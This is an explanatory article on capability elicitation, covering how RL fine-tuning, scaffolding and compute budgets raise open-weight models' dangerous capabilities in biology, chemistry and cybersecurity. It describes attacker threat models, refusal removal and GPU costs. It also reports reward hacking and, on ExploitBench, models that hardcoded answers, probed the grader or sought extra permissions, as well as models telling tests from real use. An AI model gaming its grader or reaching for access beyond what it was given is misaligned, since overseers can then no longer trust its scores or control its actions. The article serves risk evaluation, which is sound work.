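# How far reinforcement learning can raise an AI model's dangerous capabilities on a fixed budget

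## What capability elicitation is and why evaluators train the model

Capability elicitation means getting the best performance an AI model can reach on a task, whether through prompting, tools, repeated sampling or further training. Developers and outside evaluators do it before a release, mainly in fields where a capable model could help someone cause serious harm, such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The simplest test is to ask the model questions and score its answers, but this measures the model as shipped and is a poor guide to what it could do if someone modified it.

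Retraining a model changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run or retrain it on their own hardware, and the developer cannot recall it after release. A developer that tests only the original model could miss that a retrained copy is far better at breaking into computer systems. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) identify this as the key flaw in the tests behind other recent open-weight releases, which reported how often a model refused unsafe requests.

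Evaluators can address this by changing the model before they test it. A Google DeepMind report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines elicitation as seeking the score the model would reach after about as much fine-tuning, prompting work and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would put in. This sets a goal but no clear stopping point, since there is always another way to raise the score. The report describes a rule of putting in more effort than the attacker as probably too conservative, and leaves open how much effort is enough.

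### One task, three methods

A harmless programming exercise can show what an evaluator can do to a model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, along with a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that lets people compare models. The benchmark has 164 small programming problems, each with a written description and several automatic checks called unit tests. One problem is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd numbers in even positions, counting from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the right answer is 12. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion weights, wrote a correct function for this problem in about 17% of attempts.

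A rollout is one complete attempt, including any reasoning and tool use. The unit tests are the verifier, the check that determines whether a rollout succeeded. Any function that gives the right results passes, however it is written, and the tests run quickly.

*Scaffolding* is software that the evaluator builds around the model without changing its weights. Here, the software runs the model's function on the example list, gives the model the result and lets it try again. A function that mixes up odd and even positions returns 1 for the list above instead of 12, and a model that receives this result has a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

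*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate examples. The evaluator collects correct functions and adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. When Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on correctly written standalone functions, the share of the 164 problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. The method requires a person or another model to supply good answers to copy.

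*Reinforcement learning* (RL) also changes the weights, but it uses the model's own attempts. The model writes many functions for the same description, the verifier checks each one, and the update makes the model more likely to write functions like those that passed. The evaluator needs problems and checks but no solutions. On the odd-numbers problem, with a 17% success rate, twenty attempts would contain three or four successes. Codex solved another problem in the same benchmark in only about one attempt in 200, so twenty attempts would usually contain no successes. The model can't learn from such a batch if RL rewards only complete success.

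### Counting successes over several attempts

A first-attempt score can understate what a patient user gets out of a model, because a patient user tries again. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The obvious way to estimate it is to make k attempts and see whether any of them worked, but the result swings a good deal from one trial to the next. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts n, count the successes c, and compute

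pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that consist only of failures. What remains after subtracting it from one is, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the formula, the share of k-sized draws containing at least one success.

Suppose a model makes 12 attempts, 3 succeed, and the evaluator wants pass@4. Of the 495 ways to pick 4 of the 12 attempts, 126 pick only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 126/495, or about 0.75. The same 12 attempts also yield pass@1 (3 out of 12, or 0.25) and pass@2 (about 0.45). At k = 10 the formula returns exactly 1, because only nine attempts failed and any ten must include a success. Estimates for k close to n are therefore less reliable when the batch is small.

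Computing 1 − (1 − 0.25)^4 from the observed success rate of 0.25 gives 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased and gives too low an answer on average, because the observed rate is only an estimate and its errors do not cancel once raised to a power.

Retrying can greatly raise a model's average score on a benchmark. The fine-tuned Codex solved 37.7% of the problems at the first attempt, and 77.5% when it had 100 attempts at each and the unit tests were used to pick out a working one. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, without using the unit tests, it solved 44.5%. Most of the benefit of 100 attempts therefore depended on having a way to recognise a correct answer. Someone attacking a computer system can often tell when an attempt has worked, but someone with a hundred different answers to a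 laboratory question often has no way to tell which is correct.

Pass@k also helps in interpreting claims about training. If training raises the first-attempt success rate of the model with 3 successes in 12 from 0.25 to 0.75, an attacker can get in one attempt about what used to take four. That is useful to the attacker, but it does not mean that the model can solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

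### Refusal and skill

An attacker may fine-tune a model to stop it from refusing requests or to make it better at harmful tasks. Wallace and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of malicious fine-tuning, and most of the confusion in this area comes from conflating them. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a refused question scores zero even if the model could have answered it. A low score on a dangerous-capability test can therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that it refused to answer.

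Removing refusals from an open-weight model is cheap, and an evaluator should assume that an attacker will do it.

Raising a model's skill, by contrast, takes training tasks from the right field, a way to score them, computing power and people who know how to run the training. Wallace and colleagues point out that much of the relevant skill is dual-use, so someone who trains a model for general science or ordinary security work may raise its dangerous capabilities as a by-product.

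If a model refuses half the questions before training, some of its improvement afterward comes from answering those questions rather than from greater skill. A fair measure of the gain in skill compares the trained model with a version of the original that no longer refuses.

### From prompting to training

Evaluators did not always train the models they tested, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* from March 2023 shows. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, biological risk and cybersecurity to probe the model with prompts. They had access to an early version with few safety measures, which partly addressed the problem of refusals, but the card puts custom fine-tuning "explicitly out of scope". The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources unaided, and concluded that it probably could not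 yet. The center could not fine-tune the model, so its finding applies only to a GPT-4 that had not been trained for the task.

Later that year Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, roughly estimated how much capability such tests might miss. They surveyed techniques that people apply after a model's initial training and sorted them into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They compared these techniques by compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C performs as well with a technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C. One of their cases is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On several benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which had taken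 about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the initial training. The individual gains are uncertain, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and warn that researchers may report the benchmarks that make their method look best. A high gain can also mean only that extra training does little for that benchmark, and a gain of 20 on arithmetic is no evidence of a gain of 20 on anything else. The cost figures are harder to dispute, and they matter for policy because very few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, but many can afford a small fraction of that. Davidson and colleagues conclude that evaluators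 should use the best techniques available and still treat the measured capability as a lower bound.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between capabilities that a model *exhibits* and those it *possesses*. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses one if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself, so it could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but not include a French–English dictionary. They add that their definition of possession leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily draw out and that people with the weights could exploit. Those are the capabilities that matter for an open-weight model.

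The researchers trained models to perform at the level of a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the lost performance without the password. On tasks with long written answers, SFT on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could tell good answers from bad, simple forms of RL recovered most of the lost performance, provided the demonstrations were not too poor.

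This is good evidence that training can uncover a skill that prompting does not reach. It is weaker evidence about skills the model never had, because Greenblatt and colleagues had put the hidden skill there themselves. In the case of Codex, training seems to have taught the model a new skill. GPT-3 solved none of the 164 programming problems, and Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a GPT model gave no better a result than training from scratch, perhaps because the set of code for fine-tuning was so large. An attacker has no reason to care whether a skill was uncovered or newly taught, but an evaluator does, since a skill that is already present may surface after a handful of examples, while a new one can take a great deal of data and computation.

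The techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed have become central to AI development. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from work done after the initial training. They also find that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes active elicitation as a partial check for a related problem, a model that someone has modified to fail an evaluation even though it still has the underlying capability.

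### Closed models

A developer that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet avoids these problems only while nobody else can change the model. Weights are files, and a thief who copies them can do whatever the user of an open-weight model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore treats stolen and openly released models together, and recommends testing versions without safeguards that suppress their capabilities.

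The other route is a fine-tuning service, in which a customer supplies training data and the developer runs the training on its own machines. The customer gets a changed model without holding the weights. How much the customer can change the model depends on what the service permits. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, wrote in its 2024 evaluation guide that others could probably improve significantly on its own elicitation, especially with access to the weights or to a more flexible fine-tuning service.

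A developer that runs such a service keeps some control. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor what customers do with a model and cut off risky enhancements, which is impossible once the weights are out. Even a customer who can't change the model itself can build better software around it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a case in which outside researchers raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, using tools and step-by-step reasoning among other techniques. For a closed model, the evaluator therefore has to estimate how much an outsider could enhance it through the service, and separately what a thief could do with the weights.

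## The simulated attacker and the budget

How capable someone could make a model depends on their resources and skills. An attacker with unlimited money, chips, data and time could build a better model and wouldn't need this one, while an attacker with none of these could only use the model as released. Evaluators therefore start from a threat model, a description of the attacker that specifies how much money and compute they have, how well they understand machine learning, whether they know the dangerous field, what data they can collect and how long they can work.

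Raising a model's skill also takes suitable tasks and people who can run the training, and money can only partly make up for a lack of either.

### Two attackers

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has strong infrastructure for RL, understands machine learning and can collect in-domain data, meaning training tasks or texts from the dangerous field. They give the compute budget only as an example, "7 figures USD in GPU hours", meaning anywhere from one million dollars to just under ten. This attacker can do a lot of further training on gpt-oss but lacks the expertise and compute to build such a model from scratch. Excluding more capable attackers makes sense when deciding whether to release a model, because an organisation that could build its own gpt-oss gains little from getting one free.

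OpenAI simulated this attacker with resources that few outsiders have. It used the RL software that it uses to train its own reasoning models, and it added in-house datasets to public ones. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice has. This matters because OpenAI's capability threshold for biology, the level at which it requires stronger safeguards, is based on how much a model helps novices. But a novice could use a model that an expert trained, and it is cautious to assume that this has happened.

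OpenAI had less time than a real attacker would. METR, which reviewed the method, could recommend only changes that were feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. Someone who downloads the weights has no deadline and can wait for better training methods. METR also urged OpenAI to state what it assumed about the compute, skill and data of "low-resource actors". It accepted the published threat model as an answer, although a seven-figure budget is large for an actor described as low-resource.

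*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives its attacker a far smaller budget of eight GPU-hours, costing under $36, on the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used to train AI models. The Princeton-led group tested its attacker on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), security exercises solved by finding a hidden string. The attacker may fine-tune an open-weight coding model, change its prompts or scaffolding, or let it try again. It gets no outside help, such as human hints or a stronger model to copy, and its only feedback comes from the verifier.

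Wei and colleagues chose the tiny budget to show that even this little computation matters. They ruled out outside information because it would make it harder to tell how much of the danger comes from the model. Within these limits, the attacker raised the model's success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline. The group acknowledges that real attackers could also browse the web, edit prompts by hand or use RL, so the result probably understates what they could achieve.

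OpenAI was trying to find out how far dangerous capabilities could be raised. The two studies don't form a single curve from $36 to a million dollars, because their models, tasks and permitted methods all differ.

### Converting dollars into GPU-hours

A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The Princeton budget was eight GPU-hours for $36, or $4.50 each. At that price, $1 million buys about 222,000 GPU-hours, roughly 28,000 times as many.

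OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run for the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours. A million dollars at $4.50 an hour buys about 11% of that. The whole run would cost about $9.5 million, which is also a seven-figure sum, so an attacker at the top of OpenAI's range could rent as much chip time as the original run used. The main obstacles to building a rival model would be a lack of expertise and data, and the cost of all the experiments that come before a successful run.

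Prices have risen since the Princeton study. Wei and colleagues used prices from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells prepaid blocks of GPU time. A worked example in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* uses a March 2025 rate equal to $3.93 per H100-hour. The page's price table lists $5.19 for US regions, ahead of an update due in October 2026. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which the consultancy IntuitionLabs revised that October, gives the new rate as $5.97. At that rate, the GPU time in the Princeton budget would now cost about $48, and $1 million would buy about 168,000 GPU-hours, or 21,000 times the Princeton budget.

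Other sellers charge less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October and a provisional median of advertised rates at $3.53, and warns that the two measures use different data. The highest on-demand list price IntuitionLabs found was $12.29, at Microsoft Azure.

| Price per H100-hour | Cost of eight GPU-hours | GPU-hours for $1 million | Share of the gpt-oss-120b training run |
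|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $22 | 365,000 | 17% |
| $3.53 (advertised median, October 2026) | $28 | 283,000 | 13% |
| $4.50 (Princeton estimate, 2025) | $36 | 222,000 | 11% |
| $5.97 (AWS prepaid, October 2026) | $48 | 168,000 | 8% |
| $12.29 (Azure list price, October 2026) | $98 | 81,000 | 4% |

The choice of seller changes the result by a factor of four to five, but the gap between the two attackers is more than ten thousandfold at any of these prices.

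An attacker with the money may still struggle to find the chips. *The Great GPU Shortage*, an article by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes on-demand capacity as sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026. The number of chips also determines how long the work takes. An attacker would need a little over nine days to use 222,000 GPU-hours on 1,000 chips, but about 19 months on 16, the number that Wei and colleagues used for fine-tuning.

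### Adaptation-time and deployment-time compute

An attacker can use GPU-hours before an attack or during it. Wei and colleagues use the term *adaptation-time compute* for computation that improves the model or its scaffolding beforehand, and *deployment-time compute* for computation the model uses while working on the target. Fine-tuning counts as adaptation, while extra attempts at the same challenge count as deployment.

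Their accounts show that fine-tuning uses most of the attacker's eight GPU-hours. The model first attempts a set of practice challenges, which takes 1.68 GPU-hours. Training it on its successful attempts takes another 4.30, and running the trained model on the 36 test challenges takes 1.12. The total is 7.1 GPU-hours, and the remaining 0.9 allows at most three more attempts at each test challenge.

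An attacker who skips the training can make up to 33 attempts at each challenge if each attempt is limited to 20 rounds of commands and replies. Raising the limit to 50 rounds cuts this to five attempts. If the model rewrites its own prompt after every failure, the budget allows 15 attempts. Each redesign of the scaffolding takes about two GPU-hours, mostly to test whether the new version is better, so three redesigns use up nearly the whole budget.

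The best split depends on the target. A login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, so the attacker has only one good chance and has reason to spend on preparation. If the target is a program the attacker can copy to their own machine, they can reset it and try again as often as the budget allows. Wei and colleagues call the login page a *stateful* environment and the copied program a *non-stateful* one, and recommend assessing the risks separately.

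An attacker pays for training once and can use the trained model against every later target, but has to pay for new attempts on each one. Someone with thousands of targets would therefore have reason to spend more on training than a test on 36 challenges suggests.

OpenAI's seven-figure budget does not specify how much goes to training the model and how much to running it. Wallace and colleagues concentrated on training the model further with RL, and separately tested whether repeated attempts or a vote among several answers would help. A real attacker with the same budget could spend less on training and more on attempts, so an evaluator who reports a budget should say how much of it went to each stage.

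### What a compute figure leaves out

The Princeton figure of 7.1 GPU-hours covers one successful fine-tuning run. It excludes the compute Wei and colleagues used to try a run twice as long and to compare two ways of formatting the training data. They point out that an attacker normally has to search repeatedly for good training settings and test whether the new version of the model beats the old one. If an attacker with $1 million needs five tries to get a good run, each try can cost only $200,000 on average.

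Neither budget includes salaries. OpenAI's attacker already has strong RL infrastructure, which a newcomer would have to build or pay others to build. Training tasks also cost money. Wallace and colleagues note that collecting data on dangerous capabilities takes careful work by experts in the field, and GPU-hours do not measure the experts' time. An attack would therefore cost more than the compute figure implies.

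Work that others have paid for has the opposite effect. The attacker starts with gpt-oss, and so gets the benefit of 2.1 million GPU-hours of training for free. Later improvements can also be free. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights. OpenAI's threat model excludes this case, and OpenAI did not ask METR to assess it.

An attacker who began with the start-up's model might need only a small budget of their own. Capping one attacker's spending therefore doesn't limit the total spent on the model they end up with. The exclusion is understandable, because a developer can't simulate every future project, but it means an estimate made before the release can go out of date even if no attacker becomes richer or more skilled.

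### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used compute to decide when a modified model counts as a new one and who is responsible for it. Wei and colleagues cite one example, California's SB 1047, as part of their reason for testing under a fixed compute budget. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Under the bill, a copy fine-tuned within a set compute limit was a "covered model derivative" and stayed under the same rules as the original. The final text set the limit at 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned beyond that limit became a covered model in its own right, and whoever had fine-tuned it took on the duties of a developer.

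An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that rate, 222,000 GPU-hours come to 8 × 10^23 operations, less than 3% of the limit, and the Princeton budget comes to about a millionth of it, so neither attacker would have exceeded the limit. The bill could still have applied to their models as derivatives, extending the original developer's duties to them, but only if the original was itself a covered model. A covered model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the 2.1 million H100-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b come to less than a tenth of that.

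The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models use a relative threshold instead. Someone who modifies such a model using more than a third of its original training compute becomes a provider, with legal duties for the modification. For gpt-oss-120b, a third is about 700,000 H100-hours, assuming that an hour of fine-tuning uses as much compute as an hour of the original training. That would cost $3.15 million at $4.50 an hour, or about $4.2 million at the AWS rate of October 2026. OpenAI's attacker would stay below the threshold with $1 million and exceed it with $5 million, while the Princeton attacker would stay far below it.

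Passing the threshold would matter little to a criminal who works in secret, but more to a company like METR's biology start-up, which releases its model openly and which a regulator can find. Yet such a company could stay far below a third, since fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the initial training in the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed. A compute threshold measures how much compute went into a modification, which can be a poor guide to how much more dangerous the model became. Wei and colleagues note that US tort law, which covers civil liability for harm, may instead require developers to consider foreseeable modifications, and one that costs $36 can be foreseeable.

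## How reinforcement learning raises a skill

Reinforcement learning uses GPU-hours to repeat a short loop thousands of times. In each loop, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm updates the model's weights. How much a given budget raises a skill depends largely on how often the model succeeds and how accurately the grader identifies successful attempts.

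### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the full method for a harmless case. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to solve mathematics, programming and logic problems using only RL, without first giving it worked examples to imitate. In each training step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, producing 512 rollouts. A simple program then scores them by comparing the final answer with the known one for mathematics problems and running a set of tests for programming problems. The model also earns a reward for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format.

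The software then turns each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse an attempt did than the model's other attempts at the same problem. The formula comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024):

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight functions to add up the odd numbers in even positions, and two pass. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each passing function gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. These figures use the population standard deviation, following *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning. The sample standard deviation would give +1.62 and −0.54.

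The last step is to update the model. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token in an attempt is assigned that attempt's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the two passing functions more likely and those of the six failures less likely. A pointless line in a passing function is reinforced as much as the line that made it work, but pointless lines also appear in failures, so the effect should largely even out over many attempts. The software limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities. Many recipes also penalise the model for drifting from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before RL. This penalty can limit what the model learns. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

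DeepSeek repeated the step 10,400 times, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's average first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Comparing attempts within a group also saves money. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* replaced that estimate with the group's average reward, so there is no second model to train.

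Training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If one of eight functions passes, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven pass, each gets only +0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the attempts use GPU time without changing the model's skill at that problem.

### Tasks the model never solves

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a group of G attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^G. The table gives this chance for groups of 16, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, and 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*. The first two values of p are the success rates for the two Codex problems mentioned earlier.

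| Success rate per attempt | Any success in 16 attempts | Any success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.64% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce one success, whether the software groups them in 16s or 64s. That may be manageable when each attempt is a short function, but it takes a lot of computing time when each is a long session of commands on a practice computer.

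The problem is common even in mathematics, where training tasks are plentiful. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small open-weight model 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used training set, and it failed every attempt on more than half of them. When they then ran RL on problems the model almost never solved, it began to earn reward on only about 6% of them. Rewarding more varied output made the model's answers increasingly random but didn't help it solve more problems.

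A reward of zero can also come from a fault in the training setup. Qu and colleagues point out that a tight limit on answer length makes problems look harder than they are, because the software cuts the model off before it finishes. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about RL on one or a few GPUs, lists the code that extracts the model's answer among the first things to check when the reward is zero. An evaluator should rule out both faults before reporting that RL added nothing to a dangerous skill.

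### Partial credit, easier tasks and hints

Partial credit lets the model learn before its first full success. Suppose that two of eight functions pass half their unit tests and the other six pass none. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.217. The half-right functions then get an advantage of +1.73, the same as a full success got in the earlier example, because the formula compares attempts only with one another. This pushes the model strongly towards half-right answers, which helps if they lead to right ones and wastes compute if they don't. Graded rewards are common; for example, the document-reading model in the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) learns from scores anywhere between 0 and 1.

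When a task has no natural partial scores, software can try to work out from the final results which steps were useful. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a path-finding puzzle. They gave a small model a list of the connections in a star-shaped network with ten branches, each ten points long, and the model had to write out the route from the centre to the end of a particular branch. One method for crediting steps has the model finish the answer several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, then compares the success rates. The model never succeeded during training, so both rates were zero and no step received credit. A method meant to encourage more varied attempts also failed.

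Adding easier puzzles worked without changing the RL algorithm. When half of the training puzzles had five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the large puzzles too. Puzzles with only two branches, or only two points per branch, did not help on their own. With two branches, for instance, the model learned to explore two and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so the researchers did not need to know the right difficulty in advance.

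In another run, a model trained only on the five-by-five puzzles solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. Prakash and Buvanesh generally limited each run to 24 hours on four H100s, or 96 GPU-hours, which would cost about $430 at the Princeton group's price. A success rate of zero before training is therefore weak evidence that a modest budget can't raise it.

Qu and colleagues got the opposite result in mathematics. When they mixed 256 hard problems with 256 easier ones, the model solved fewer of the hard problems than it did after training on the hard ones alone. Most of the improvement was on problems it could already solve. It helped to put the opening of a written solution in the prompt and let the model continue from there. After training both with and without these openings, the model's pass@8 on the hard problems was about 13% higher than with any of the mixtures.

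The most likely explanation is that large and small puzzles need the same search procedure, while two mathematics problems may have little in common. Qu and colleagues also trained a model on two problems, one easy and one hard. Including the easy problem made progress on the hard one slower than training on the hard one alone, though the slowdown was smaller when the two were closely related. An evaluator who wants to raise a model's success rate above zero in a dangerous field therefore needs someone who can write easier tasks that use the same skill, or supply the first part of a solution.

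Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that reward by itself mostly makes a model's existing behaviours more frequent, and that reaching new ones takes something more, such as search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools or new information. The solution openings fit this account well, since they gave the model information it lacked. The path-finding result fits less well, because the easier puzzles came without solutions and the model still learned a task it had always failed.

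### Graders in security, biology and chemistry

In computer security, the target itself often serves as the verifier. As Wei and colleagues note, someone who breaks a cipher can read the message, and someone who breaks into a database can retrieve data they couldn't reach before. In CTFs, a program can verify success just by comparing the submitted string with the hidden one.

R1-Zero's training needed about 5.3 million scores, and no laboratory could supply that many experimental results. An experiment in biology or chemistry can take days or weeks, costs money each time, and may fail for reasons unrelated to the plan it tests. Evaluators in these fields therefore mostly score written answers, using multiple-choice questions, rubrics or a grading model.

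Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a model can get them right by luck. With four options, eight blind guesses contain two right answers on average, and both get the same +1.73 as a function that works. RL rarely stalls on such questions, but it also rewards some reasoning that only happened to end on the right letter. Pure luck should mostly cancel out over many questions, but RL will still reinforce test-taking habits that improve the odds, such as ruling out oddly worded options.

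A rubric lists the points that an expert expects in a good answer, and a person or a model checks which of them an answer includes. Rubrics suit open-ended questions and allow partial credit, but an answer can cover every point and still describe a procedure that would fail in the laboratory.

A grading model can score any kind of text quickly, but it has its own biases. DeepSeek trained one to judge how helpful answers were, using another model's comparisons of pairs of answers. To reduce bias, it ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order, and kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. It avoided grading models for mathematics, programming and logic because it had found that models exploit them during large-scale RL. In the final RL stage of R1, R1-Zero's successor, it used preference scores in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training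 on them could also lead the model to exploit them.

Other things being equal, a score gain from RL is better evidence of skill when the field is security than when it is biology or chemistry. This matters for the gpt-oss study, which covers both kinds of field.

### ExploitBench's graded checks

Even in security, a pass/fail grader can give most attempts a score of zero. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) avoids this by dividing a hard task into parts that a program can check. The benchmark uses 41 already patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a description, the patch and a copy of the vulnerable software. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call. The grader checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the flawed code to taking full control of the program.

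In the main test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then a research preview without public access, achieved full control on 18 of the 41 flaws. The other eight models never did, so a pass/fail grader would have given them all zero. The graded checks separated them: Claude Opus 4.7 triggered the flaw in 24 cases and reached the middle tier in 12, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered it in 5 and never reached the middle tier. If someone trained these models with RL, the graded checks would reward partial progress long before a full success.

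The checks are also deterministic, so the same submission with the same random seed always gets the same score. Lee and Brumley argue that this makes them suitable for training as well as testing. A grading model can give two identical attempts different scores, and RL then treats one as better than the other. Using the same grading code in training and evaluation also avoids a possible mismatch between two graders. Lee and Brumley advise against training with the automatic prompts that their software can send to a stuck model, since the model may come to depend on them.

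The argument is plausible, but Lee and Brumley did not train a model to test it. Training and testing can share a grader without sharing tasks, but the benchmark does not set any flaws aside for training. An evaluator who trained and tested a model on the same 41 flaws could not tell whether it had become better at this kind of work or had only learned those cases.

### Higher scores without the skill

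RL reinforces whatever earns the reward. If the only unit test for the odd-numbers function is the list 5, 8, 7, 1, then a function that always returns 12 will pass and get the same advantage as a correct one. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Once all eight attempts use the trick, they all earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and nothing pushes the model towards a real solution.

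Faulty checks can make a capability estimate too high or too low. Suppose a model can solve 30 tasks out of 100, and the checks on another 20 accept a trick. RL can then raise its score from 30 to 50 with no gain in skill. But the compute used to learn the trick could have been used to learn the tasks, so an attacker with the same budget and a better grader might end up with a more capable model than the evaluator did.

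Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. One of the book's remedies for a reward with several parts is to make it depend on a correct answer. Applied strictly, this removes partial credit and can bring back the problem of zero reward, so the evaluator has to balance that risk against the risk that reward rises without accuracy.

Models try such shortcuts even without RL on the benchmark. When Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs, they found 429 submissions in which the model used a fixed value instead of working out the right one. None earned credit, because the grader runs each submission three times with different random values and requires success every time. In another 19 cases, models had looked for information about the grader or tried to get extra permissions, and the test environment blocked them. The strict rule also denies credit to a real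 attack that works in only two of the three rounds.

A model can also raise its score by finding a published answer on the web or remembering one from its training text. The flaws in *ExploitBench* are public, and people have written about how to exploit them. Lee and Brumley saw models use general techniques from such material rather than copy whole solutions, but do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. They use random values that change, so copied numbers fail, but a model could still remember the method.

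A gain can be real even when the model used a published method, because a real attacker can look things up too. But the attacker might have found the method without the model, and a score that depends on published answers is weak evidence of how the model would handle a flaw that nobody has written about. To find the source of a gain, an evaluator can read the highest-scoring attempts, then test the trained model on new tasks and rescore its old answers with a different grader. If the gain disappears under the new grader, the model was probably exploiting the old one. If it disappears only on new tasks, the model may have memorised answers or learned something too narrow to transfer.

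## The gpt-oss experiment in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the gpt-oss model card alongside its study of malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Wallace and colleagues used RL to train one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for cybersecurity, then compared both with other models of the time. The cybersecurity scores barely changed, but the biology scores rose, mostly because the model stopped refusing questions and could search the web.

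A later version of the study appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Wallace and colleagues ended the 2025 abstract by saying that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the ICLR abstract, they conclude instead that the net new harm from the release is limited.

### Two retrained versions of one model

Wallace and colleagues studied gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 117 billion weights. They started with a near-final version, whereas the model card covers the released one, so scores in the two documents are close but not exactly comparable.

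OpenAI had already given the model a great deal of RL on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields, using methods similar to those behind its reasoning model o3. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected further RL to improve the model in particular risk areas rather than dramatically change its general ability. A model that had received less RL might gain more from the same training.

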